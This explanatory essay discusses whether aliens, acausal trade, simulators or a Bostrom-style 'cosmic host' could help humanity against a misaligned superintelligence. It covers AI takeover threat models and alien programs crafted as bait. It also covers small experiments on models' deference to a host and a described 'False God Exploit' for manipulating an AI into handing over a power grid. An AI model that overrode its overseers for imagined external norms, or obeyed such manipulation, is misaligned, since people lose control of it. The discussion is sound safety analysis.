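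Some supporters would settle for help after human extinction. People could preserve their genetic information in the hope that a friendly civilisation would one day defeat the AI and recreate humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin, 2018) also lists resurrection among the ways aliens might help. But by then the AI would have had decades or much longer to grow, and the rescue would work only if the AI had left the remains intact.

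There would be no delay if the aliens were already here. According to the "zoo hypothesis", they watch Earth without revealing themselves, as wardens watch animals in a nature reserve. If they read the internet, they have already seen the forum post asking for help, and no radio message is needed. Baum and colleagues mention a suggestion that hidden aliens might make friendly contact once people begin a long-term METI programme, so a formal request could conceivably matter. But such aliens would have watched people suffer wars and plagues without stepping in. They might act only when an AI from Earth threatened somebody else, and they might harm people when they did.

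### Could a call make things worse?

A call for help against AI tells any civilisation that hears it that Earth may soon be dangerous to them. Suppose a tribe that has never met outsiders sends its neighbours a message that it has discovered fire and the fire is going to kill it. The neighbours might teach the tribe to use fire safely. They might also take advantage of its weakness, clear a firebreak around it and let it burn, or kill the whole tribe before the fire could spread.

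People might not be able to explain to another civilisation what they wanted. An article summarised in *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a forum discussion, argues that nobody can translate a language without shared context or interaction. If the article is right, neither side could convincingly promise not to attack. Each might then do whatever would be safest if the other were hostile, which could mean striking first. The article concludes that advertising our location is reckless.

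Aliens may already be able to detect Earth, since its atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Matthew Barnett, in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, doubts that malicious, expanding aliens would wait for a message before attacking. Turchin considers the risk from sending messages minuscule, because he thinks it very unlikely that there are aliens who are near enough to attack but still need a message to find us. A call for help is probably harmless, but mostly because aliens are unlikely to be close enough to answer it.

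### A warning meant for our own AI

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending other civilisations a warning that needs no reply. A misaligned superintelligence would probably want to spread beyond Earth, and its quickest method might be to transmit a program that takes over any civilisation that runs it. While people still control their transmitters, they could warn other civilisations not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth without first checking that no malicious AI is in charge here. The AI couldn't stop a warning already on its way, because no later signal could overtake it.

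The warning might save its recipients. The Andromeda galaxy, for example, is 2.5 million light years away. If its inhabitants refused to run the program, the AI would have to send ships. Ships travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, and the inhabitants could use that time to prepare their defences.

But the proposal is also meant to help people on Earth, by changing what an AI expects to gain from seizing control. If other civilisations are on their guard, the AI can expect to conquer less, so a takeover should be slightly less attractive given the risk of failure. The message could also ask its recipients to treat an AI better if it had been good to its makers. An AI that expected to meet them would then have a reason to keep people alive and comfortable. The message would probably be in the AI's training data, so the AI would know about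 the offer.

Probably nobody could receive the warning. A radio beam spreads as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a dish 300 metres across, about the size of Arecibo's, could just read a message from 50 light years away. Andromeda is 50,000 times as far, so a civilisation there would need a dish 15,000 kilometres across, which is wider than the Earth. Supporters reply that advanced civilisations may have enormous receivers. But a civilisation that can build one has probably either made its AI safe or been replaced by it, and has little use for the warning. The warning would be most useful to a civilisation at about our stage, a stage that may last only a century or two.

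The recipients would also have to understand the message. The proposal mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language intended to make sense to any civilisation with physics and computing. When a critic asked whether physicists who had never seen CosmicOS had deciphered it, a supporter didn't know of any test. People could run one cheaply before paying for a transmitter. A more awkward problem is that the designers of CosmicOS meant its readers to understand a message mainly by running it as a computer program, which the warning tells them not to do.

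Even if the warning arrives, the AI may not care. Suppose the AI has an even chance of taking over, and could get 10 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people. If the warning removes a share f of the prize, a takeover is still worth trying as long as

0.5 × (1 − f) > 0.1

The warning would therefore have to remove more than 80 per cent of the prize to change the AI's decision. A message that hardly anybody receives might remove a thousandth, and would affect only an AI that was almost undecided. The warning could also make the AI hurry to reach its targets before they were ready.

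An offer of better treatment is more promising than a threat of resistance, because the AI would give up so little by being kind to people. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and leaving people the Sun would mean giving up one of them. If the AI sees a one in a billion chance that somebody will reward its kindness with a tenth that many stars, its expected reward is at least 10 stars.

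But an AI that controlled every transmitter on Earth could kill everybody and send out pictures of happy people, and distant civilisations would have no other source of news. Those civilisations might also distrust all AIs, even ones that had treated their makers well. In the early days, when people could still fight back, the AI might lose much more than one star by sparing them. An AI could also consider what distant civilisations want without any broadcast, so it is unclear how much the message adds.

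The proposal lists some drawbacks. If people later built an aligned AI, civilisations that had received the warning might distrust everything it sent. Campaigning for the broadcast could also make people who worry about AI look eccentric. One commenter also warned that the broadcast could show aliens who had never thought of building an artificial mind that it was possible.

### A message that contains an AI

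People who call for help have to wait years for an answer, but a message sent long ago could arrive tomorrow. Within twenty years, a call could bring help from only seven star systems, while a listener might hear from anywhere in the Milky Way, or even another galaxy, if the senders started early enough. This greater reach is one reason Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, considers listening more dangerous than sending.

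Signals from an expanding civilisation would arrive before its ships. Barnett imagines one that spreads in every direction at 90 per cent of light speed. Its ships would have travelled nine-tenths as far as its signals, so they would occupy 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, of the volume the signals had reached. Anybody listening in the other 27.1 per cent could hear from the civilisation before meeting it. That share would be 87.5 per cent if the civilisation expanded at half the speed of light, but only about 3 per cent at 99 per cent of light speed.

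A program that arrived by radio would mean nothing without instructions. Turchin describes how senders could supply them:

1. They build a beacon, such as a star that dims in an obviously artificial pattern, to attract astronomers.
2. Near the beacon, they place a weaker transmitter that repeats a stream of ones and zeros.
3. They arrange the stream as pictures, line by line, as early television did. Pictures should be a good choice because eyes evolved independently at least 50 times on Earth.
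4. They show radio parts, which anybody with a radio telescope should recognise, next to a symbol for each part.
5. They use the symbols to draw the plans of a very simple computer.
6. They send a program for it, along with some reason to run it.

Even a very simple computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. People on Earth wouldn't have to build such a computer, because they could simulate it on a modern machine and run the program much faster.

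At 100 bits a second, a sender could transmit about 400 megabytes a year. The physicist Richard Carrigan estimated that a human mind would need about a gigabyte, which would take two and a half years to send. But an AI model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 2,500 years. The sender could use a faster transmitter or send a much smaller program that learned after it arrived. The human genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, fits in less than a gigabyte.

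Turchin suggests several kinds of bait. The senders could offer cures, cheap energy or access to a galactic version of the internet, or promise power to whoever ran the program first. They could also warn of an enemy and invite people to join an alliance against it. The best bait for a civilisation afraid of its own AI might be a program presented as a way to make AI safe. Turchin grants that any of these offers could be honest.

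### Could people make such a message safe?

Carrigan first worried that signals from space might infect the computers of volunteers who helped SETI analyse its data. Programmers objected that the computers kept data separate from programs, and that aliens couldn't guess how to attack programming languages they had never seen. In a later article, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, Carrigan added that a message could instead contain bait that led people to build something dangerous. The programmers' objection doesn't apply to such a message, because people would translate it themselves.

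Michael Hippke and John Learned similarly conclude that people who want to avoid any risk would have to destroy a complex message from space. Displaying and analysing it may require computers, and nobody can be certain of having removed every danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted their paper's abstract in his blog post *Malware from Space* (2018), and commented that malicious AIs are more likely to enslave us.

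Turchin adds that the sender, like other attackers, needs to succeed only once. People could run the program on an isolated computer, but they would still have to read its output. If they used its plans for a medicine or a machine, they would be acting on advice they didn't fully understand. They would also know much less about the program than developers know about an AI they trained themselves, and it is already hard to tell what goals those systems have.

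The danger may be imaginary, though. The article about translation gives reason to doubt that anyone could write instructions for complete strangers. A few transmission errors could also stop a program from working, but the sender could transmit it again. Barnett thinks a powerful civilisation nearby that wanted to contact us could easily have built a beacon we would have noticed by now. He thinks there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the arguments against the danger is sound. If they all fail, he puts the chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction within 1,000 years at 10–20 per cent. This gives an overall risk of 0.1–0.2 per cent, though he says his estimate could easily change.

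### Why run an alien AI at all?

If people were very likely to build a misaligned AI, they might have less to lose by running one sent by another civilisation. Barnett quotes an argument for this by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. If the senders' AI is misaligned, running it will end badly, but people who were heading for disaster anyway have lost little. If the senders built a friendly AI, Christiano thinks we should be "happy with that AI taking over Earth".

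By "friendly" Christiano means friendly to the civilisation that built it, so he needs a reason for humans to welcome it. He appeals to the veil of ignorance, the idea that we should judge a rule as if we didn't know whom it would benefit. If one of two civilisations will align its AI and the other will fail, members of both might agree, before knowing which was theirs, that the successful AI should take over both worlds, since otherwise one world goes to an AI that nobody wanted. He also suggests that civilisations which can't communicate might cooperate through reasoning alone, though he admits that whether to be so cooperative towards aliens is a complicated question.

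Even if this argument is right, it's possible that no humans will survive. It may therefore persuade someone who wants the universe to contain flourishing minds of some kind, but not someone who wants her children to live. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, is sceptical of the argument. Barnett thinks it hardly matters, because he expects people to align their own AI fairly well.

### What might contact bring?

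Baum and colleagues went through the ways in which contact could turn out, from the best to the worst.

| Result for humanity | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| Good | People learn that they aren't alone. Aliens discuss science, explain how to avoid a catastrophe, or help with hunger and disease. People defeat a hostile visitor, perhaps because other aliens rescue them. |
| Neutral | Aliens hide, escape our notice, or turn out to have nothing useful to say. |
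| Intentional harm | Selfish aliens eat, enslave or attack people. Aliens who care about everybody remove humanity because it threatens others, or use Earth's resources for something they think is better. |
| Accidental harm | Aliens bring a disease or an invasive species, demoralise people, or lose control of a physics experiment or an AI. |

Baum and colleagues give no probabilities, and they warn that a long list of harmful outcomes doesn't make harm likely. More hopefully, they suggest that civilisations that expand too fast may ruin themselves, so the survivors could be ones that don't need our resources. But they also allow for survivors that expand as fast as they can without ruining themselves. They consider a rescue by a second group of aliens possible but rather unlikely.

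Soares used odds to compare two futures. In one, aliens who have aligned their own superintelligence arrive tomorrow, take over the whole region of the universe that people could otherwise have reached, and use it for their own goals. In the other, a misaligned AI built by people does the same. The percentages below are his odds converted to probabilities and rounded, and "about 0" means less than 0.5 per cent.

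| How the future goes | Aliens in charge | Misaligned AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% as good as possible | 1% | about 0 |
| Less good, but still a utopia | 1% | about 0 |
| Pretty good: full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022, or better | 43% | about 0 |
| Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious life | 22% | 10% |
| The same, with little or no conscious life | 27% | 90% |
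| Worse than an empty universe | 5% | about 0 |
| About as bad as possible | about 0 | about 0 |

On these figures, aliens have about a 46 per cent chance of producing a future that is at least pretty good, while a misaligned AI has almost none. Like Bostrom, Soares expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would. But shared values also make terrible outcomes more likely, because conscious aliens can be cruel in ways that matter to us. Anyone who thinks some fates are much worse than extinction should therefore worry about the 5 per cent.

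Soares calls the numbers very rough and unstable. They also measure how good the universe would be, not whether any people would be left in it. His best guess is that most aliens wouldn't be happy to see us, and that many would trade with people only because they couldn't kill them. He concludes that humanity shouldn't destroy itself and hope that aliens make good use of what is left.

Soares's figures also need adjusting before they apply to a message. His wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the other two-thirds sent messages as often as those AIs did, running a program received in one would give a 30 per cent chance of a pretty good future or better. But Turchin expects dangerous messages to be the most common kind, as spam is in email, because a program that turns each world it captures into a new transmitter will spread.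 If each misaligned AI sent ten times as many messages as each civilisation with a friendly AI, only a sixth of messages would come from friendly senders, and the chance would fall to about 8 per cent. Those odds would be attractive only if people were nearly certain of failing with their own AI.

### When one group can decide for everybody

Any group with a strong enough transmitter can send a message, whether or not its civilisation has decided that doing so is wise. In October 2017 the private organisation METI International and its partners used a transmitter in Norway to send a greeting towards a planet about 12 light years away. No international body had to approve it. Nobody can expect a reply before 2042.

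Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several groups, all of them well-meaning, can each take an action that would affect everybody. Each judges independently whether the action would do more good than harm. If any one of them decides that it would, the action happens, so the result depends on the most optimistic group. If the action is in fact harmful and each of n groups has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

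1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly going ahead, a single group will probably do no harm. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent, and with 100 it is over 99 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, even when they are confident themselves. A group that wants to send a call for help should ask why others who could have sent one didn't. In the discussion of the warning proposal, a supporter countered that the debate about METI has gone on for decades and that anybody who waits for agreement will wait many more years. He is probably right about the delay, but people who can't persuade anyone else in all that time should become less sure of their judgement.

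The curse is much more serious for an alien program than for a call. A radio call that reaches nobody does no harm, and groups need expensive equipment to send one. If the program's code were on the internet, anybody with a good enough computer could run it. Suppose a million people downloaded it, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of running it. The chance that nobody ran it would be about one in 22,000. Some might want power, some might believe the bait, and others might agree with Christiano that humanity was doomed without it.

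Under the protocol that SETI researchers adopted in 2010, the discoverers of a confirmed signal were to publish it, including any information it contained. Turchin recommends that they instead keep the signal and the position of its source secret, refuse to run any program in it, and wait until humanity has its own AI. But secrecy, too, would let a small group decide for everybody, and that group might be tempted to use what it learned to seize power. Secrecy might also fail, because others who learned where to point their telescopes could record the message themselves.

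Researchers could at least agree on a procedure before any signal arrives. They could announce the discovery but withhold the signal's contents and position until reviewers from several countries had examined it, with no single reviewer able to release any code in it. This would give people time to think, though probably not much if the signal were strong enough for other astronomers to find.

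## Could minds we can never contact influence our AI for the better?

A message to another star would take years to get a reply, and any program in that reply might be a trap. But distant minds might help us without anyone sending a signal. People could build an AI that wants to do what superintelligences elsewhere would want it to do, and leave it to work out what that is.

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) called this the Hail Mary approach, after the long, desperate pass that an American football team throws when it is about to lose. He considered it second-best to giving a superintelligence a goal such as humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Nobody knew how to write such a goal into a machine, and the Hail Mary approach is for people who run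 out of time before they find out. *Value porosity*, a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, claimed only that the approach could raise the chance of an acceptable outcome.

The other superintelligences can be any distance away, because the AI on Earth does everything the approach requires and nothing has to reach it from them. But people have to give the AI the goal while they still control it, so the approach can't rescue anyone from a system that has already escaped.

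### Copying them, asking them or looking for their beacons

In the original version, our AI would copy whatever it believes alien superintelligences build. If it thought they filled their galaxies with flourishing creatures, it would do the same here. But it could only guess at what they build, so people would have to tell it what counts as a close enough copy. To us, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure would rate the cylinder as closer. The programmers might also have to define space, time and matter in code.

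Our AI could instead imagine asking for instructions. It would search its model of the world for places where a superintelligence probably exists. Then it would imagine a message appearing in front of that superintelligence, describing our AI's situation and requesting the source code of a program to run here. Nobody would send the message, and our AI would run the program it expected to get in reply.

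This leaves the hard part to an alien superintelligence, which may know how to write a program that carries out the wishes of whichever civilisation runs it. But it could instead choose a program that carries out its own wishes. Bostrom suggests consulting many alien AIs, perhaps by letting the programs they would choose negotiate a joint proposal while sealed off from the outside world. People would first have to tell an AI they haven't yet built how to recognise a superintelligence and how to question it about its preferences. Our AI might also guess the program wrongly, particularly if it is less capable than the mind it is imagining.

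Looking for beacons would avoid the imagined conversation. Alien AIs might predict that some civilisations will build AIs that look for a certain distinctive structure, and might make that structure as a beacon to influence those AIs. However, the alien AIs would know very little about us, so they might be unable to help the particular people alive on Earth. They might also waste huge amounts of resources trying to build more beacons than their rivals.

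### Trade between AIs that never meet

Bostrom's new idea in 2014 was to use acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that can predict each other but not interact. Suppose two AIs are too far apart to ever exchange a signal. One wants copper statues to exist, no matter where, but copper is scarce where it is, so it can make either 10 copper statues or 100 iron ones. The other wants iron statues, and can make either 10 iron statues or 100 copper ones. If each makes the kind the other wants, there will be 100 of each kind instead of 10.

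Neither can see what the other does, so each is tempted to cheat. But suppose the second AI makes copper statues only if it predicts that the first will make iron ones, and its prediction is right with probability q. The first AI can then expect 100q copper statues if it cooperates and 10 + 100(1 − q) if it cheats. Cooperating is better if q is above 0.55.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The first AI should therefore cheat, because it can't affect the second and gains 10 more by making its own statues in any case. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its choice is evidence of. The first AI should then cooperate, because its cooperation is evidence that a good predictor has cooperated too.

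### A cheap thing to want

The two AIs in the example use all their resources for each other. Bostrom wanted trade with our AI to take far fewer resources, so he proposed giving it a "porous" value. A porous value covers an enormous region but uses almost none of the resources in it, as a sponge fills a space but leaves plenty of room for water.

For example, our AI might want at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the universe we can observe. A cookie is some small object, such as a particular data file. Our AI can make one here using almost no resources, but it needs other AIs to make them in regions it will never reach. So it has a reason to offer those AIs influence over what it does here in return. If some of them care about creatures like us, they can use that influence to have our AI look after us. It can do this better than they could, because it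 knows who lives here.

The cookie has to meet five requirements:

- it is cheap for a superintelligence to build
- it is easy for us to program our AI to want it
- another civilisation at about our level would find it difficult to discover
- another superintelligence would find it easy to discover
- nobody is likely to make it as a side effect of doing something else

Cookies have to take few resources to make, or making them would use up the gains from trade. Civilisations at our level shouldn't be able to find the recipe, because they can't offer what a superintelligence can and might make cookies by accident. But a superintelligence has to be able to find the recipe without being told, or it won't know what our AI wants.

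A data file seems the best candidate, since people can describe one without first settling what the world is made of. A superintelligence could make a septillion (10^24) different files using few resources, so it wouldn't have to guess the exact one. But there are about 10^301,030 possible files of only a million bits, so the right one would have to stand out in some way. Economists use the term "Schelling point" for a choice that stands out enough for people to arrive at it separately. People have to think of the file first, but Bostrom wants one so obscure that only a superintelligence would think of it.

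He also explains why a file containing the human genome wouldn't work as the cookie. The idea is that only AIs that came from species like ours would know the genome, and they might be the ones most likely to care about us. But in a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could make the cookie. In a universe large enough for other species to share our DNA, for almost every other possible genome, there would also be AIs that wanted it. An advanced AI could then write down nearly any genome and expect to please somebody, so the cookie would no longer pick out AIs with origins like ours.

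### How many galaxies would be left for us?

People could add a porous value to whatever other goal they tried to give the AI. Let U₁ be the AI's score on that main goal, and U₂ its score on the porous value, which runs from 0 to 1. U₂ might be the share of alien AIs that build a cookie. Bostrom combines them like this:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is zero or more

U = U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is negative

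The weight γ (gamma) sets how much the porous value matters, and ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that keeps cookies valuable to the AI even when U₁ is zero. The second line ensures that more cookies always improve the score. With γ at 0.1, and ignoring ε, a main score of 100 becomes 110 if every alien AI builds a cookie. A main score of −100 becomes −110 if none of them does and stays at −100 if all do.

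Suppose people try to make U₁ represent what humanity wants, but fail and end up with an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It can turn 10^11 galaxies into paper clips, and γ is 0.1. If 1 per cent of alien AIs built a cookie in return for its help, U₂ would rise from 0 to 0.01 and the AI's score would be multiplied by 1.001. The AI would be willing to give up to about 10^8 galaxies, a thousandth of its total, for that increase.

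Bostrom assumes that very little of this payment reaches us. Alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of the gains from the trade, only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values get only 1 per cent of the say within that group. Humanity is left with 10^8 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 galaxies. (One online copy of the paper gives 10^9 galaxies for the payment and a thousand for humanity. Both figures are ten times what the formula in that copy implies.)

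| Share of alien AIs that build a cookie | Most the AI would pay | Left for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million galaxies | 100 galaxies |
| 10% | 990 million galaxies | 990 galaxies |
| 100% | 9.1 billion galaxies | 9,100 galaxies |

If other civilisations are expanding too, our AI may get far fewer than 10^11 galaxies. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) estimates that each expanding civilisation will eventually control between about 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. At the lower figure, the same calculation would leave humanity one ten-thousandth of a galaxy, which is still about 10 million stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way.

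The idea is attractive because much of what people want takes few resources by cosmic standards, so an AI that cared about us very slightly might still do us enormous good. This is also why Bostrom likes mixing several goals together. He argues that if each added goal is at worst neutral, people risk only slightly diluting the future they wanted.

### Who would get a say?

The way U₂ counts cookies also matters. Suppose U₂ is the share of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and that only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence. Even if every superintelligence cooperated, U₂ would rise by only 10^−200, and our AI wouldn't give up a single atom for that.

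U₂ could instead be the share of superintelligences that build a cookie. But then an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself, and rivals might waste as much on copies as the influence was worth. Bostrom would therefore count only AIs that arose independently. That gives each AI a reason to stop others from arising, though most would be out of its reach. Our AI might also want to stop others from arising, so he suggests leaving out any alien AI that ours could have affected.

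Very large numbers of traders cause further problems. Our AI has limited influence to give away, and if too many AIs share it, each share is worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie. Bostrom would limit the trade to some number of the "closest" AIs, where closeness might include similarity to ours. There may also be many other young AIs that want cookies. If distant AIs are already going to make the kind our AI wants, it can benefit without giving up any influence. To prevent this, our AI could count only cookies made in order to trade with it. It would then have to work out how many cookies there would have been if it had wanted something else.

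People would most like to trade only with human-friendly AIs, but they don't know how to program "human-friendly." They could instead use an easier test that tends to pick out the same AIs. Bostrom imagines, for example, accepting AIs that began as copies of biological brains and rejecting those that came from a computer simulation of evolution. Another test might use the time between some milestone in a species' evolution and its first AI, if people had reason to think that slower or faster species built kinder AIs. He doesn't claim to know that either test would work.

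He also considers making our AI value things more the earlier they are built, so that it would reward AIs that lived before it. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, something built 10,000 years earlier would be worth about 10^43 times as much. Such an AI might fixate on very unlikely stories about extremely early minds, and those minds might have values unlike ours.

### What could go wrong?

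The goal may be as hard to install as good values. A cookie is easy to define, but the goal also requires recognising superintelligences, judging whether they arose independently, and working out what they would have done if our AI had been different.

Developers also don't write a modern AI's goals as a formula. It may be easier to make an AI care about people than about files in places nobody will ever see, because today's models already learn a good deal about human values from text, and developers can watch how a model treats people. They can't assume that the porous value would survive if the main goal went wrong, because the same faulty training might spoil both.

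Most distant minds may not care about us either. Soares thinks most aliens wouldn't be glad to meet us, so he would expect few of the traders to be friendly. The galaxy sum allows for this, but it also assumes that the rest are indifferent to us on balance. Minds that dislike us could trade for influence too, and harming us can take as few resources as helping us. If a hostile group had as much influence as the friendly one, it might cancel out the help or offer our AI something in return for keeping people alive and suffering.

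A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* is more hopeful. The commenter says that an alien without consciousness would find the fuss we make about it absurd, and that such differences in values favor trade. This is probably because parties who want different things can often satisfy each other while giving up little they value. That makes it easier for minds to live with one another, but it helps us only if somebody wants what we want.

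Our AI might also refuse to trade. An AI that followed causal decision theory could want cookies to exist everywhere and still give up nothing for them, because giving something up wouldn't cause any to appear. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a related earlier suggestion, that people who want to do as much good as possible might act as though they had agreed to give up resources here in exchange for resources in universes that have far more. But nobody made that agreement, and the post acknowledges that even people who share this aim may reject the argument.

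*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes small experiments from early 2026 that give a little evidence about what current systems would do. (ECL is "evidential cooperation in large worlds", or cooperating with distant agents because they probably reason as you do, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Language models answered questions that separate the two decision theories, with and without a written constitution that recommended ECL. With the constitution, the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 percentage points towards evidential decision theory, those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved 6. People therefore seem able to influence a model's decision theory, although a model that favours cooperation in its answers might not give up vast resources for it in practice.

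The distant AIs would also have to predict ours without knowing that Earth exists, so they could only guess what young AIs in general tend to want. Bostrom accepts that his scheme works only if acausal trade leads to widespread cooperation, and thinks other hopes for a good future may depend on that too.

People could benefit even if there were nobody to trade with, because our AI would treat us well as long as it thought a distant trading partner probably existed. But nothing it observed could confirm that one did, and if it later decided that one was unlikely, it would have no further reason to be kind.

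Finally, distant minds could threaten to build something an AI hates instead of offering to build something it wants, if the AI cares what they do. In *Babyeater's dilemma*, a forum discussion about cooperating with alien civilisations, one commenter objects to simulating other worlds to bargain with them, because any world with the right goals could then blackmail us. When γ is 0.1, a threat to withhold cookies could never be worth more than about 9 per cent of what our AI has, because U₂ stays between 0 and 1. A threat against the AI's main goal would have no such limit. It could adopt a rule of ignoring threats, but it would need a reliable way to tell them from offers.

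The Hail Mary approach could still be useful despite these objections. If people were about to launch an AI they couldn't align, giving it a small porous value might be better than nothing, provided that hostile minds were rare and blackmail was unlikely to work. But it would be foolish to launch the AI sooner because it had such a value.

### The cosmic host

Ten years later, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asked what our AI might owe to such minds. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might include civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, people running a simulation of our world, or gods.

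He thinks there probably is a host, because one could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. We may be living in a simulation, in which case somebody built it, and many religions hold that there is a God.

The members of the host might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. They might develop similar values as they mature, or coordinate by predicting one another. Bostrom argues that we would have practical and moral reasons to respect these norms. Similarly, if several people in a shared sleeping compartment want the window open, a fellow traveller may have a duty to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to shut it. The host would also probably know more about right and wrong than we do. He concludes that we should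 try to build a superintelligence that becomes "a good cosmic citizen", cooperative, modest and willing to follow the host's norms.

Bostrom also suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence. People know little about the norms and have little power beyond one planet, while a superintelligence would be better at both discovering the norms and acting on them. He tentatively infers that the host dislikes delays that greatly increase the risk that nobody ever builds one, though short pauses that end by themselves should worry it less. If a delay doesn't add to that risk, the host may prefer that people solve alignment first.

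### Help or obedience?

Both proposals have our AI consider distant minds, but their aims differ. In the Hail Mary approach, people give others some influence in order to get a better future for themselves. A good cosmic citizen would follow the host's norms even where they conflicted with what people wanted. It might still be kind to us, but only as far as those norms allowed.

Bostrom gives reasons why the host might allow people a good deal. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so they are easy to satisfy, and the host may like neighbours who don't want everything. It may therefore hope that we align our AI with ourselves. But Bostrom also describes a case in which the host might want our attempt to fail. If failed attempts at alignment nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, our failure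 would give the host another member with that goal. An AI that obeyed such a host would be misaligned with people.

The argument for obedience also depends on many assumptions. Advanced minds must be rational in roughly the way we are, be able to coordinate across distances that may rule out any contact, and care what happens in places they don't control. They might keep to themselves, hide from one another, or disagree. If they did share rules, those rules would have to bind us morally, since a rule that holds only because the strong can impose it is domination. And our AI would have to discover the rules by thought alone. If any of these assumptions is false, an AI could sacrifice human interests for a norm that doesn't exist.

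*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* shows how much an AI's guess about such norms depends on which model is guessing. Models faced 30 invented dilemmas, based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, and chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host. Nearly all ranked following the host last. A constitution written on the assumption that the host probably exists raised Gemini 3 Pro's choices for the host by 17 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 3. A version that kept the abstract reasoning about cooperation but left out everything about aliens and simulations raised Gemini's choices for the host by 25 points instead of 17.

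In one dilemma, the constitution that favoured the host led several models to reject the host's option, which would have let trillions of simulated beings go on suffering. That constitution also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. One model argued that no trustworthy partner in other worlds would accept torture as a side effect, but it chose the host's option when run without step-by-step reasoning. The tests are small, with three runs in most cases, and the models read the constitution in a prompt instead of being trained on it. It also isn't clear how much they were reasoning and how much they were responding to familiar phrases.

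The post also describes discussions between models about the cosmic host. Claude Opus 4.1 argued that the idea was a way to avoid politics, since it shifts attention from what people should decide about superintelligence to what some unknown being might want. A Gemini model described a "False God Exploit", in which an attacker exploits an AI's deference to the host. For example, the attacker might persuade the AI that the host wants it to hand over control of a power grid, and neither the AI nor its owners could check with the host.

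Bostrom presents his paper as a draft that leaves out many relevant considerations. Its advice to build AI that is humble, patient and willing to share is fairly safe, since these would be good qualities even if there were no host. Building an AI that would overrule people whenever it thought the host wanted it to is much more dangerous.

### Would simulators count as helpers?

If we live in a simulation, the people or machines running it could step in directly, without a bargain. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true, though he doesn't say which: nearly all species like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, those that survive hardly ever run them, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

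Simulators would easily meet two of the conditions for a rescue. They could act in time, because they might be able to pause the world while they decided what to do, and they could delete a rogue AI. But like the hidden aliens of the zoo hypothesis, they don't seem to have stepped in. Bostrom suggests they might hold back because interfering would make their project worthless or because they want us to choose freely. He compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but wouldn't inject the child with a serum to guarantee it.

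We therefore have no grounds to rely on simulators for help. They might even be running the simulation to see what a rogue AI does. Bostrom also mentions that a simulation might run only until its inhabitants build superintelligence, in which case even a perfectly aligned AI might not save us.

Even if no simulators exist, the possibility of them could still influence our AI. As in Nelson's scheme, it might spare people in case it is in a simulation. But it might misjudge what simulators want and conclude, for example, that starting a war would keep the simulation running longer. In another of the conversations, Claude Opus 4.1 observed that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens call for entirely different principles. Distant aliens have to offer our AI something to get its cooperation, while a simulator could rewrite it or switch it off.
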